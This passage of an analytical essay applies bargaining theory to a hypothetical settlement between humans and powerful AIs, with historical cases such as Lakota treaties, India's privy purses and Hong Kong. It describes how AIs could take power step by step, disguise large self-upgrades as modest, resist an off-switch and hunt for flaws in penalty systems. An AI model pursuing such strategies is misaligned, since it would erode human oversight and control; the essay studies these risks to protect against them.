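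In the simplest case, each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the pot. Suppose δ is 0.9, so that owning the whole pot forever is worth 10, and *c* is 2, so that fighting a war is as bad for humans as losing the whole pot for two periods. Humans with half the pot would win half the time, so a war would be worth 3 to them (half of 10, minus 2).

Now the AIs take 2% of the pot. If humans accept this, they keep 48% for the current period, worth 0.48. They can still fight in the next period, when a war will be worth 4.8 − 2, or 2.8, which is 2.52 after discounting. The total is 3.00, the same as they would get by fighting now, so they have no reason to fight. If the AIs took 3%, accepting would be worth 2.90, and humans would fight.

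In general, the AIs can take c(1 − δ)² per period. This amount doesn't depend on how much humans have left, so the AIs can take another 2% each period. By Fearon's formula, humans who start with half lose everything in 25 periods without a fight. They would probably lose it sooner. Once they are down to 20%, a war is worth 2 − 2 = 0 to them, which is no better than losing everything peacefully, so the AIs could take the last 20% all at once in the sixteenth period.

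Schelling called such step-by-step demands *salami tactics* and joked that a child must have invented them. *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski 2023) quotes his passage about a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

The humans in the example are acting sensibly. At the outset, they value what they will keep over the sixteen periods at 3, the same as a war, because the good periods come first and they discount the bad ones that follow. People alive in the sixteenth period might wish their predecessors had fought, but by then fighting would be pointless.

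Fearon compares this with bargaining over something that has no effect on power, where the AIs could take c(1 − δ), or 20% of the pot, at once and humans would keep their remaining 30% for good. Humans therefore resist much harder when a concession would strengthen the AIs, yielding 2% at a time instead of 20%. But after ten periods the AIs have taken the same 20%, and they continue to take more in later periods.

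A period is the time the AIs need to turn new resources into strength. Faster AIs would take smaller amounts more often, so their yearly total would barely change. The cost of war matters much more, because humans lose their share gradually only if they are still willing to fight. If *c* were 5 instead of 2, a war would be worth nothing to humans who held half the pot, so they would give up all of it in the first period. Given the likely death toll, the higher value may be more realistic.

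### When the slide stops

The outcome changes if the odds respond less strongly to what each side holds. Suppose the AIs' chance of winning is ½(1 − *b*) + *bx*, where *x* is their share of the pot and *b* is the strength of that response. Equal shares then give even odds whatever the value of *b*. When *b* is 1, each side's chance equals its share, as before. When *b* is 0.5, another 10% of the pot adds only five percentage points to the AIs' chance.

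International relations scholars call a situation *defence dominant* when it is hard to take territory from a defender, and *offence dominant* when it is easy. In Fearon's model, defence dominance means *b* is below 1, so a side that loses ground loses strength more slowly. Offence dominance means *b* is above 1, so a small gain makes the next gain much easier.

With *b* below 1, the slide can stop at

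x = ½ + c(1 − δ)/(1 − b)

When *b* is 0.5, this is 0.9, so humans keep 10%. At that point they would still have a 30% chance of winning a war. A war is therefore worth 3 − 2 = 1 to them, the same as keeping 10% of the pot forever, so they would fight any further demand.

This is less comforting than it looks, because it assumes that humans with almost nothing would still win a quarter of the time. Guerrillas have sometimes done well against much richer opponents, but it's hard to believe that people who have handed over their power stations, factories and data centres would do so. With these values of *c* and δ, humans keep something only if their chance of winning with almost nothing is above 20%, which means that *b* is below 0.6.

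Here is how humans would fare in the model if they started with half the pot:

| Response of the odds to shares (*b*) | Humans' chance of winning with almost nothing left | Human share after 10 periods | After 20 periods | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 25% | 23% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 0% |

After ten periods, humans have a larger share in the bottom row than in any other, but they are about to lose everything. The more a concession weakens them, the smaller the demands they will tolerate, so their share shrinks slowly at first. A settlement in which humans give up little in the early years may therefore be the most dangerous kind.

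Under offence dominance, who loses depends on the starting shares. When *b* is 2, AIs that begin with more than 30% of the pot eventually take all of it, while AIs that begin with less have to make concessions themselves and fall back to 20%. The formula assumes that both sides are equally good at turning resources into strength. On that assumption, offence dominance seems to favour humans, who own nearly everything today. But AIs that could do more with each chip would need a starting share of less than 30% to take the whole pot.

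The outcome also depends on the AIs making the demands. When *b* is 1, neither side would ever start a war just to escape the current division, and Fearon notes that the side making the offers then has all the bargaining power. If humans made the offers, the AIs would slowly be eliminated by the same arithmetic. Fearon conjectures that if every change needed both sides' consent, a division that neither would fight over would last. In the simplest case, humans lose everything because the AIs can take things first and leave humans to choose between war and acceptance.

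### Concessions that change the odds suddenly

In Fearon's model, states avoid war because one can always find a demand small enough for the other to accept. There may be no such demand if what they dispute can't be divided, or if a small piece of it, such as the far bank of a river, is decisive.

Suppose that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share until humans give up one particular site, which suddenly raises the AIs' chance. In the example, humans would rather fight than give up the site if doing so raised the AIs' chance by more than about 2.2 percentage points. AIs that preferred the current division to a war would then leave the site alone, and the concessions would stop there. AIs that preferred war would attack. Both sides would be better off if the AIs took the site and promised to ask for nothing more, but humans couldn't rely on that promise.

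Humans can be better protected when a single concession would greatly weaken their bargaining position than when each concession weakens it slightly, because their refusal to make the large concession is believable. However, that refusal is also where a war is most likely to start.

### What the AIs might ask for

Most land would do little to improve the AIs' chance of winning a war, except for places with mines, ports, power stations or chip factories. But conceding farmland could make the humans' share shrink faster even if the AIs hardly used it. Humans who had given up their fields and bought food from the AIs would suffer far more in a war, which raises *c*, and the AIs' demands grow in proportion to *c*.

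Energy would strengthen the AIs more directly, because they could use it to run more copies of themselves and build more machines. Humans keep more leverage by supplying electricity than by handing over a power station, because they can cut off the supply if the AIs demand too much but can't easily get a station back. Even a supply adds to the AIs' strength over time, since the robots they build with it will still be there after the power is cut off.

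Computing power is the most direct case because the AIs run on it. Humans could try to ration it, but they are unlikely to act as a single party. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models what happens when an AI can buy something it needs from several identical groups of people. The groups undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs what they sell. If one small group controls the supply, that group can stay better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent of humans. Everyone else has to rely much earlier on the AI caring about them or on the small group's generosity. A government that sold chips to the AIs could therefore benefit from a concession that weakened everyone else.

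The AIs might also demand that humans stop building new AIs, which could become the existing AIs' rivals or side with humans. Unlike giving up a share of the resources, this concession would leave humans with everything they hold. But each unit of resources would add less to their strength, so their odds in the next round would be worse at every possible division.

Giving AIs a right to self-improve would have a similar effect, because they would get more strength from whatever they already had. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since allowing limited self-improvement also allows a limited power shift. But the states in Fearon's model do manage to bargain over limited power shifts. If AIs improved in small steps that everyone could measure, the likelier danger would be a long series of steps, each acceptable on its own.

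Humans might not be able to measure how large each AI upgrade is. Wolitzky (2023), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, shows that when one side sees the other's offers imperfectly, it must sometimes reject them, even if each side knows exactly what the other wants. If humans approved every upgrade that looked modest, the AIs would gain by making large upgrades look modest. Humans must sometimes refuse to discourage this, and the less accurately they can measure upgrades, the greater the risk that bargaining breaks down.

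The off-switch is Goldstein's other example. An AI that let humans switch it off would be agreeing to have less power, so it has reason to resist. For humans, giving up a working switch would probably be a sudden loss. A compromise may not help, because a switch that covered 90% of data centres would be worth little if the AIs could keep running in the other 10%. Humans should be more willing to fight over the off-switch than over almost anything else on the list, and the AIs may be too.

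The switch also lets humans stop a decline in their share before it happens. In Mohseni's two-period model, humans can halt the development of stronger AIs after the first period and keep their current terms, and they do so whenever they expect worse terms later. Halting may leave both sides poorer than a deal would have, if the AIs could have committed to good terms. But if humans give up the ability to halt, they have to accept whatever bargain the stronger AIs will make.

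### Which parts of human autonomy could go

A concession is fairly safe if it doesn't change who would win a war, how much either side would lose in one, or whether humans could refuse the next demand. Some concessions that look minor don't meet this standard. Humans make almost no use of the rest of the solar system, but if they gave it up, AIs with factories there could become far stronger than anything on Earth. Giving AIs money isn't safe either, because they could spend it on chips.

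It would be safer to give AIs things they value as ends in themselves. Thompson's paperclip-maker would gain less strength from a tonne of paperclips than from a tonne of zinc. An AI that wanted to discover prime numbers could receive the numbers, while humans kept the computers that found them. The AIs might refuse such concessions if they cared about having more power in the next round.

Humans could probably let AIs decide a good deal about everyday life, such as the design of buildings, the speed limit or the price of train tickets. People might resent it, but they would be about as able to resist a later demand as before. Letting AIs run hospitals and payment systems is riskier because it raises *c*, even if the AIs run them very well and nobody thinks of it as a concession.

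The freedoms that matter most for bargaining are less visible in daily life. People need to communicate privately and organize to strike, and they need to inspect data centres to notice if the AIs have taken more than they agreed. A ban on private communication would take the AIs no resources to maintain and would make it much harder for humans to oppose anything else.

Political rights for AIs are a difficult case. Fearon suggests that parties negotiating over an electoral system face the same problem as states negotiating over territory, because the system affects how strong each party will be in later negotiations. Goldstein proposes letting AIs take part in democratic institutions to make war less likely. If their votes could help them win more votes, or if every new copy of an AI could vote, a small initial share of political power might grow. A fixed number of seats would be safer if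 the AIs couldn't vote to change the number.

People may also value control for its own sake. Barnett has argued that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm humans and could satisfy them with few resources. Mohseni agrees for humans who care only about what they consume. But humans who also want to be able to correct the AI will be better off than before AI only if it cares enough to accept correction, even if its own goals are modest. If these people lost the off-switch, they would lose something they value in itself, as well as bargaining leverage.

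### When accepting a poor offer invites a worse one

In Fearon's model the AIs know exactly how much a war would hurt humans. In practice they would have to guess, and they could learn from what humans accepted. According to Thucydides, Pericles warned the Athenians that giving in to Sparta would bring a greater demand at once, because the Spartans would think Athens had yielded out of fear.

*Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) finds that this needn't happen. Suppose the AIs have an even chance of winning a war, which would do them damage worth 5% of the pot. They don't know whether the damage to humans would be worth 10% or 30%. Humans would accept any share of at least 40% if it were 10%, and any share of at least 20% if it were 30%. If the AIs think the higher figure is more than about 43% likely, their best choice is to offer 20% and risk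 a war.

If humans accept, the AIs learn that a war would hurt humans badly. But 20% is the least that humans in that position would take, so the AIs have nothing to gain by reopening the deal, even if they are free to do so. The economist Jean Tirole reached a similar conclusion in 2016 for a relationship in which one side makes a new offer every period. That side does best to find the right demand at the start and then repeat it.

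Gieczewski shows that Tirole's result is fragile. Suppose humans are slightly more willing to fight in some years than in others, perhaps because of a bad harvest or a new government, and the AIs can't tell which kind of year it is. A slightly larger demand will then cause a war only if humans are already close to their limit and it is also a year when they are more willing to fight. Halving the increase halves what the AIs gain from it, but cuts the risk to about a quarter. A small enough increase is therefore always worth trying. Each time humans accept, the AIs can rule out the possibility that humans were close to their limit, and try again.

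If this continues long enough, humans are certain to fight eventually. In this model they are no weaker than when they started, whereas in Fearon's model they lose the means to fight and surrender without fighting. Gieczewski proves the result for humans who ignore the future. It also holds for humans who care less about the future than the AIs do, if the AIs can commit to a schedule of demands. If humans are at least as patient as the AIs, AIs that can commit will stop before war becomes certain.

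Accepting a poor offer is more dangerous when refusing it would lead to a temporary breakdown instead of a final war. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) models a negotiation in which one side makes an offer every period, and if the other refuses, both get nothing for that period. Suppose the AIs don't know whether humans would settle for 10% or hold out for 30%. Humans who would settle for 10% still have a reason to refuse low offers, because the AIs might then believe they would hold out for 30% and offer that from then on.

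The AIs have to open with more than 10% to get these humans to reveal themselves. If humans have a δ of 0.6 and think there is a 40% chance that the AIs could give them 30%, the opening offer has to be 22%. Once humans accept, the AIs know they can offer 10% in every later period. In Fey and colleagues' model, the first offer was already the minimum, so later offers could not be lower.

Patience helps humans. If their δ were 0.9 and they still saw a 40% chance of getting 30%, the AIs would have to open with more than 30%, and the trick wouldn't benefit them. The trick works on humans this patient only if they think the chance of getting 30% is below one in nine. Hwang also finds that the side making the offers must be fairly willing to take risks, so a cautious AI that could give 30% would simply offer it.

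Humans might also announce a minimum before talks began and refuse to consider anything lower. In Hwang's example, a union announces that it won't discuss a wage below $10 an hour. This works only if the union never changes the minimum, because an employer who has seen it fall to $9 won't believe it can't fall to $8. Humans would also have to choose a figure the AIs were likely to meet, or they could lose deals that would have helped both sides.

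Humans would be negotiating about many things at once, perhaps with several AIs. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar, 2026) studies disputes in which everyone can see who gives way. A company that concedes to one union can no longer claim to be tough with the others. Similarly, if a government gave in over electricity, the AIs might be less willing to believe that it would fight over the off-switch, even if the electricity itself did little to strengthen them.

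This may partly explain why weak states so often defy strong ones. *Goliath's Curse* argues that giving in damages a weak state's reputation, and that a strong state can make up for this by demanding less or offering something in return. But strong states often misjudge how much is needed. AIs could make the same mistake, and if humans refused a 2% demand to protect their reputation, they would risk a war over something that wasn't worth one by itself.

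AIs would probably pay attention to what a concession revealed. In the simulated nuclear crises described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), versions of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85%, 62% and 71% of their games respectively, and often discussed whether a threat was credible. The models evidently knew the theory of commitment and credible threats, though nothing was at stake in these games.

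## What happened to agreements between unequal parties

Nobody has yet made a settlement with an AI, so the closest test of the prediction is how people have treated weaker groups they had agreements with. The longest record comes from the United States, which made almost 600 agreements with American Indian nations between 1784 and 1911, while it grew from a poor country with hardly any army into one of the strongest in the world. If a weaker party's share depends on the harm it can do, the terms for those nations should have worsened as the United States gained power over them.

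### How the terms of Indian treaties changed

The political scientist Arthur Spirling tested this in *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012). He used a computer to compare the wording of the documents and found that they differed mainly along one scale, from texts full of words like "friendship" and "peace" to texts that took land and resources, with words like "relinquish" and "reservation". He used each document's position on this scale as its harshness score. According to Carlos, Feir and Redish's *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, Spirling included agreements that the Senate had rejected, as well as the laws and presidential orders that replaced treaties after 1871.

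Spirling found that the terms of agreements between the United States and Indian nations became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. He found little change after 1871, when Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with Indian nations, though historians often treat that year as a turning point. He concludes in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), a summary of the research, that when one side has overwhelming power, the particular institutions make little difference to the weaker side. That is a lot to infer from one reform. The 1871 change affected who negotiated for the stronger side but gave the weaker side no new protection, so we can learn little from it about whether better institutions would have helped.

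Spirling's score also measures wording, and a harshly worded treaty could still have paid well. Wood (1992) studied payments in an agricultural economics thesis, *The elasticity of force*, and concluded that the government used its military strength to buy Indian land more cheaply.

According to Carlos and colleagues, the early terms were better because the new American government had little money and feared an invasion from Canada, and because Indian nations could have sided with a European power against it. By 1790 the government had decided that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war started by a few intruders on Indian land would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth. In the terms used earlier, the stronger side's cost of war was high and the prize was small.

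The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and the European rivals withdrew. Using the borders of modern counties, Carlos and colleagues found that an Indian nation was more likely to give up land in a county when more settlers lived in the county next door, even after allowing for settlers in the county itself. Growing demand normally lets a seller hold out for a higher price, but here the terms got worse as demand rose, which suggests that the owners were less and less able to refuse. In some counties the government changed the terms several times, with up to five separate land transfers.

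### When settlers bargained and when they fought

*Raid or Trade* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) examines why relations between settlers and Indians began fairly peacefully but became so violent. It models the two sides as choosing between fighting over land and negotiating for it. The choice depends on the relative costs, so better weapons on one side make fighting more likely, according to a summary of the theory in The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*. The pattern over time fits the theory, since treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, after which war became the usual way to settle disputes, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' short account of the paper, also titled *Raid or Trade*.

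This is a slight problem for the bargaining model, which predicts that when both sides know one of them has become stronger, the weaker one will accept worse terms rather than fight. Anderson and McChesney's answer is partly that the people who wanted the land no longer had to fight for it themselves. When settlers relied on local militias, they had to risk their own lives. A standing army let them leave the fighting to soldiers and the expense to taxpayers elsewhere. After the Civil War the United States kept about 25,000 regular troops, a third of them in the military division that covered much of the Great Plains. According to a review from the Independent Institute, one of Anderson's later books argues more bluntly that the army needed someone to fight.

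Another reason is that the government couldn't control its own citizens, or didn't try very hard. In 1851 more than 100 Indian nations in California signed 18 treaties, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million, or 11% of the total. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties and hid them, and the nations lost the land without compensation. One of California's senators argued that once mining on the reserved land became profitable, the whole US Army couldn't keep miners out. If he was right, no federal promise about that land could have protected the nations much, even if the negotiators were sincere.

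### The Lakotas

The Lakotas, or western Sioux, are a useful case because their bargaining position improved before it collapsed. In 1851, at Fort Laramie, the United States recognized the territories of several Plains nations and received the right to build roads and military posts in them. *The Diminishment of the Great Sioux Reservation* (Neville and Anderson, 2013) puts the Sioux territory at about 60 million acres, about the size of the United Kingdom.

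The government also promised the nations $50,000 a year in goods. The text they signed provided for fifty years of payments, but Bernholz and Pytlik Zillig report that the Senate later cut this to ten, with up to five more if the president chose. This reduced the promised total from $2.5 million to between $500,000 and $750,000.

In the 1860s the U.S. Army built forts along the Bozeman Trail, a route to the Montana goldfields that crossed Lakota hunting grounds. Lakota fighters under Red Cloud attacked the forts and the traffic between them until the government asked for peace. Under the second Fort Laramie treaty, in 1868, the army abandoned the forts. The Lakotas gave up claims to some outlying territory, but they received a reservation covering what is now South Dakota west of the Missouri River and could keep hunting on land beyond it. Any later sale of reservation land would be valid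 only if three quarters of the adult men signed.

These terms reflected the Lakotas' ability to make one road too expensive for the United States to keep open, though they couldn't have conquered the country. A historian whom Neville and Anderson quote calls this the only time the US Army gave in to a "hostile" Indian leader.

Six years later an expedition led by George Custer found gold in the Black Hills, at the western edge of the reservation. The Lakotas were probably not much weaker than in 1868, but the land was now worth far more to the United States. They were also becoming easier to starve as they lost the bison herds, which had provided their food and most of their materials.

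The Supreme Court recounted what happened next in its 1980 opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation*. In 1875 the government offered to buy the Black Hills for $6 million or rent them for $400,000 a year. The Lakotas wanted at least $70 million, and the talks failed. That November President Grant secretly decided that the army should stop keeping prospectors out. In December the government ordered Lakotas hunting outside the reservation to return by the end of January. Winter made that impossible, and the government then sent the army after them.

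The Lakotas and their allies destroyed Custer's force at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but the victory didn't help them in the negotiations. The army took the weapons and horses of those who surrendered, leaving them dependent on government food. In August Congress voted to stop paying for that food unless the Lakotas gave up the Black Hills and their hunting grounds outside the reservation. Officials arrived in September with the agreement already written. Only 10% of the adult men signed, far short of the required three quarters, but Congress made the agreement law anyway in February 1877.

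ND Studies' *Standing Rock Reservation*, a North Dakota history resource, puts the loss in 1877 at 40 million acres. In 1889 Congress split what was left into smaller reservations and opened another 9 million acres to settlers. Subtracting both from the original 60 million leaves about 11 million, or 18%. This figure is rough because the early totals include hunting territory that was never part of a reservation.

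The Lakotas eventually won in court. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the government had taken the Black Hills without fair payment. The lower court had put their 1877 value at $17.1 million, nearly three times the government's offer, and added 5% interest a year. The dissenting justice pointed to an earlier finding that the government had spent more than $43 million on food for the Sioux. The majority did not accept this as payment for the land, because the government had made the Sioux dependent on the food.

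The Lakotas have refused the money a court awarded them for the Black Hills because they want the land. *Black Hills holy lands still not for sale* (Nauman, 2025) reports speculation that the fund has grown to more than $1 billion. A single mine in the Black Hills produced about $1 billion in gold over a century. The award shows that American law could recognize the wrong once the remedy was only money, but no court has ordered the government to return the land.

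### India's princes

When British rule in India ended in 1947, more than 500 princes ruled states in and around the new country. These states had 28% of the population of the Dominion of India, according to a court judgment excerpted by Tax Management India. Britain's treaties with the princes had lapsed, so each prince could legally join India, join Pakistan or try to remain independent.

Few of the princely states could have resisted the Indian army. Hyderabad, the richest, held out until September 1948, when Indian troops took it in five days. But the new government was also dealing with the violence of partition and a war in Kashmir, and hundreds of separate disputes would have been a serious burden. So it offered to let the princes keep their titles and some privileges, and to pay them an annual sum called a *privy purse*, if they merged their states into India.

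The promise to India's former princes was about as formal as a domestic promise can be. According to LawLens's case summary, the merger agreements guaranteed their privy purses, and the constitution of 1950 made the purses a direct charge on the national treasury and exempted them from income tax. The purses cost about 58 million rupees a year at first and about 48 million by 1970, partly because heirs often received less. Inflation had also roughly halved what each rupee could buy.

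By then the princes had nothing left to withhold, because the government ran their former territories and commanded their former soldiers. Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, wanted to abolish the purses, which many Indians saw as an insult in a poor democracy. Several princes had also joined parties that opposed her. In September 1970 a constitutional amendment to abolish the purses passed the lower house but failed in the upper house by one vote.

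The government then tried to act without an amendment. In orders dated 6 September 1970 (reproduced by Casemine), it withdrew recognition from the rulers and immediately stopped their payments. The Supreme Court struck the orders down in December. On the day of the judgment, a member of the upper house asked whether the government would seek a two-thirds majority for new legislation or dissolve the lower house (Rajya Sabha, 1970). Gandhi called an election, won more than two thirds of the seats, and passed the amendment in December 1971.

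Some former rulers challenged the amendment in the Supreme Court of India, arguing in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao v. Union of India* (1993) that India had agreed to pay the purses in exchange for their sovereignty. The court upheld the abolition of the purses. The princes had already given up their sovereignty and could not take it back, while India was supposed to keep paying them every year.

The case weakens the hope that a settlement will last if it costs the stronger party very little. In 1970 the purses took only about a thousandth of the central government's spending, but a large majority disliked the payments in principle, and the princes had no way to impose serious consequences for abolishing them. Constitutional protection did delay abolition. The princes received their money for about twenty years, and the court's ruling in 1970 gave them one more year. They also kept much of their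 private property, including palaces that some turned into hotels.

### Hong Kong

In the Joint Declaration of 1984, Britain agreed to return Hong Kong to China in 1997, and China promised the territory a high degree of autonomy for fifty years, including its own courts, currency, taxes and civil liberties. Hong Kong's people were not a party to the agreement, and neither they nor Britain could have defended the territory against the Chinese army. Their leverage was economic, because Hong Kong brought China foreign money, trade and expertise, much of which could have left if investors had lost confidence. China also hoped that a successful handover would make reunification more attractive to Taiwan.

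Here is the size of Hong Kong's economy compared with mainland China's, at market exchange rates, beside the main events:

| Year | Hong Kong's economy as a percentage of the mainland's | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 13% | Britain and China sign the Joint Declaration |
| 1997 | 18% | China takes over and leaves most institutions in place |
| 2003 | 10% | About half a million people march against a security law, and the local government withdraws it |
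| 2014 | 3% | Beijing insists on screening candidates for chief executive, and months of street protests fail to change its mind |
| 2020 | 2% | Beijing imposes its own security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature |

In 2021 Beijing also changed the election rules, reducing the legislature's directly elected seats from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and limiting voters to candidates approved by a committee. Britain declared China in breach of the Joint Declaration. China's foreign ministry had already said in 2017 that the declaration was a historical document with no practical significance.

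The overall trend fits the prediction, but the timing fits only loosely. Hong Kong's relative weight had already fallen below 5% by about 2010, ten years before the security law. In 2019 it was under 3%, yet huge protests still forced the local government to withdraw a bill that would have allowed extradition to the mainland. Beijing had less to lose from a crackdown as Hong Kong's economic weight declined, but the protests were probably its immediate reason for acting.

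The parts of the agreement that survived include Hong Kong's own currency, free movement of capital, low taxes and courts that foreign companies use for commercial disputes. China benefits from all of these because it still tightly controls its own currency and capital markets. The political freedoms, the part that gave people in Hong Kong some means to resist further changes, went first.

### Weaker parties that kept or regained something

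In *McGirt v. Oklahoma*, Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, argued that Oklahoma had no right to try him for a crime committed on land the United States had promised to the Creek Nation in the 1830s. In July 2020 the US Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four, ruling that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation, so it still existed for the purposes of federal criminal law. The reservation covers about 3 million acres and includes most of Tulsa. Oklahoma's courts soon applied the same reasoning to other nations, and the recognized reservations came to cover more than 40% of the state.

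The Creeks had no military power in 2020, so a theory based only on each side's ability to harm the other would not have predicted this ruling. They had an old promise and a court whose decisions the government obeys. But the ruling didn't return privately owned land, so residents of Tulsa kept their houses. Congress could still abolish the reservation by passing a law that clearly says so. In 2022 the court restored some of Oklahoma's authority by allowing it to prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations.

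Whether the stronger party obeys a ruling depends heavily on what it would have to give up, as an earlier case shows. In 1832, the same court held in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Carlos and colleagues describe how little the ruling helped. The land was fertile and had gold on it, President Andrew Jackson supported removal, and in 1835 a minority of Cherokees signed a treaty giving up the land. The army then forced the rest to march to Oklahoma. In their 2021 working paper, Carlos and colleagues note that losing territory can strain a society until it splits, which makes it easier for the other side to find somebody willing to sign.

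Indian communities in Michigan did better, although they had no famous court victory. Officials pressed them to move west in the 1830s, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought, partly with savings from treaty payments. Carlos and colleagues think this was probably because settlers wanted land in Michigan less than land in places such as Georgia.

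Monaco has lasted unusually well for a small state, though France surrounds it on land and could occupy it within hours. In 1861 its prince gave up about 95% of the territory to France in return for 4 million francs and recognition of his independence, and Monaco has kept the remaining two square kilometres or so ever since. When the two governments quarrelled over taxes in 1962, France set up customs checks at the border, and the next year Monaco agreed that most French citizens living there would pay French income tax. France got what it wanted without annexing Monaco. Annexation would have brought France very little and broken a rule against conquest that it relies on too.

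That rule has protected many other states that couldn't defend themselves. Almost no recognized country has permanently disappeared through conquest since 1945, although many did before then. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition of much stronger countries forced it out within seven months. The coalition had its own reasons, including oil, but Kuwait survived because other powerful states were willing to fight for it.

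How Finland kept its independence fits the bargaining model better. The Soviet Union attacked in November 1939 and would almost certainly have won a long war. But it lost more than 100,000 soldiers in about three months, several times as many as Finland, and settled for about a tenth of Finland's territory. Finland lost another war to the Soviet Union in 1944 and again avoided occupation. For decades afterwards it was careful not to offend Moscow, but it held free elections and ran its own economy.

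### How far the record applies to AIs

The Lakotas, the princes and Hong Kong are well known partly because their agreements failed visibly. Agreements that last attract less attention, and a different selection of cases could make the prediction look much worse. Spirling's evidence avoids part of this problem because he used nearly all the documents. But they all involve the same stronger party, in a century when its population, army, railways and demand for land grew together. This makes it hard to separate the effect of military power from that of demand for land, or from American officials' growing belief that Indians had no real right to the land.

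The agreements also lasted very different lengths of time. The 1868 treaty lasted less than ten years, the privy purses about twenty, and Hong Kong's political autonomy 23. None of these figures applies to AIs, whose relative strength could change much faster than that of the United States or China.

In several of the counter-cases, some people on the stronger side cared about the weaker party. American judges read treaties as promises, and lawyers spent decades on the Black Hills claim. AIs might have no such faction unless they had learned some human morality or come to find the same laws useful. Shared morality didn't always help the weaker party. Indian voters ended the privy purses largely because they thought hereditary privilege was wrong, and AIs with moral views of their own might object to human wealth in the same way.

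The stronger parties also usually needed something from the weaker ones. China still uses Hong Kong's banks, and the United States once needed Indian allies and safe roads. AIs that could run their own industry might need less from humans than any government has needed from its neighbours. For both reasons, the record probably makes humans' prospects look better than they are.

Other differences would favor humans. Settlers wanted the land that Indians lived on, while AIs able to expand into space would have somewhere else to go. Many treaties also failed because the US government couldn't or wouldn't restrain the settlers and miners who ignored them. A group of AI copies with the same goals might have much less trouble controlling its members, so if it decided to keep an agreement, humans would have less reason to worry that individual copies would break it.

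## Ways to make an early agreement last

AI copies with the same goals might find it easy to keep an agreement, but would still need a reason to keep it once they could get more by breaking it. In the bargaining model, the most they will leave humans is the humans' chance of winning a war plus what the AIs would lose by fighting even if they won. Some proposals are meant to keep those losses high, and others to stop the AIs' odds of winning from rising. The most ambitious would change the AIs so that they kept the agreement whatever their odds of winning.

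### Penalties that grow with the AIs

To keep deterring AIs from breaking the agreement, a penalty would have to grow with their wealth. Suppose every AI chip needed a new digital permit each month to keep working, and the office that issued the permits would stop issuing them if the AIs broke the agreement. AIs with a thousand times as many chips would then have a thousand times as much to lose.

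The AIs also have to believe that the penalty will work. Suppose they would lose half of what they owned, but thought they had a 90% chance of disabling the locks first. Their expected loss would then be only 5%, so the penalty could protect a human share of at most 5% from AIs that were sure to win.

Once the AIs had broken the agreement, people might also decide that punishing them was pointless. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests handing retaliation to AI systems that would carry it out anyway. The paper is mainly about a deal between the United States and China, but humans and AIs could use the same device. Unlike a dead hand, such a system could answer a small breach with a small penalty. Small penalties matter because the AIs in Fearon's model take 2% at a time, and nobody would believe a threat to wreck the world's data centres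 over 2%. Goldstein revives a related idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested in 1955 that rivals publish lists of the penalties for each attack. For example, a list could name, for each human city, the computing cluster that the AIs would lose if they attacked it.

Forethought worries that neither side could easily check whether the other's system would do what its owner promised. In an agreement between humans and AIs, the AIs would probably understand the system better than people did. They would have years to look for a flaw, and the penalty would seem as strong as ever until they found one.

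### Limits on the AIs' growth

Goldstein proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities and restricting how AIs are used to improve other AIs. If the AIs' odds of winning never rose, they would gain no bargaining power for a renegotiation.

The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux, in *Bargaining over power* (2011), explains why a rising side might agree to this. He starts with a two-period version of the preventive-war problem in which, as applied here, the AIs make the offers. Humans will fight in the first period if

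p₂ > [(1 + δ)p₁ + (1 − δ)c] / δ

Here p₁ and p₂ are the AIs' chances of winning a war in the first and second periods, and *c* is what humans would lose by fighting, even if they won. Suppose p₁ is 30%, δ is 0.9 and *c* is a tenth of the pot. Humans will then fight in the first period if they expect p₂ to be above about 64%, even if the AIs offer them the entire pot in that period.

Chadefaux then lets the two sides bargain over both the pot and the sources of their strength. War never happens in this version, however fast the AIs could have grown. If the AIs' chance of winning a war would otherwise have reached 95%, they can give up enough weapons or computing power to keep it below 64%, and they prefer that to fighting while they are still weak.

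But the AIs will offer humans only what they could expect to get from a war today, which in the example is about 65% of the pot over the two periods. An agreement of this kind can preserve the bargaining position humans have when they sign it, so signing now would be worth far more to them than signing after the AIs' odds of winning had reached 95%.

States have often made such bargains. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, partly by destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Thirty years later, France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a shared authority, the European Coal and Steel Community, which could fine members but had no troops. Chadefaux thinks its monitoring was still useful because it would have given early warning if either country had started to rearm. Monitoring chips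 and electricity might give similar warning about AIs.

The naval limits lasted less than fifteen years, because Japan withdrew. Japanese nationalists had long resented the limits, and in 1930 one of them shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a follow-up treaty. Chadefaux cites the shooting to show that domestic politics can prevent a government from giving up power, and he adds that a new leader may not honour the old one's promises.

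He describes several other obstacles, most of which look worse for AIs:

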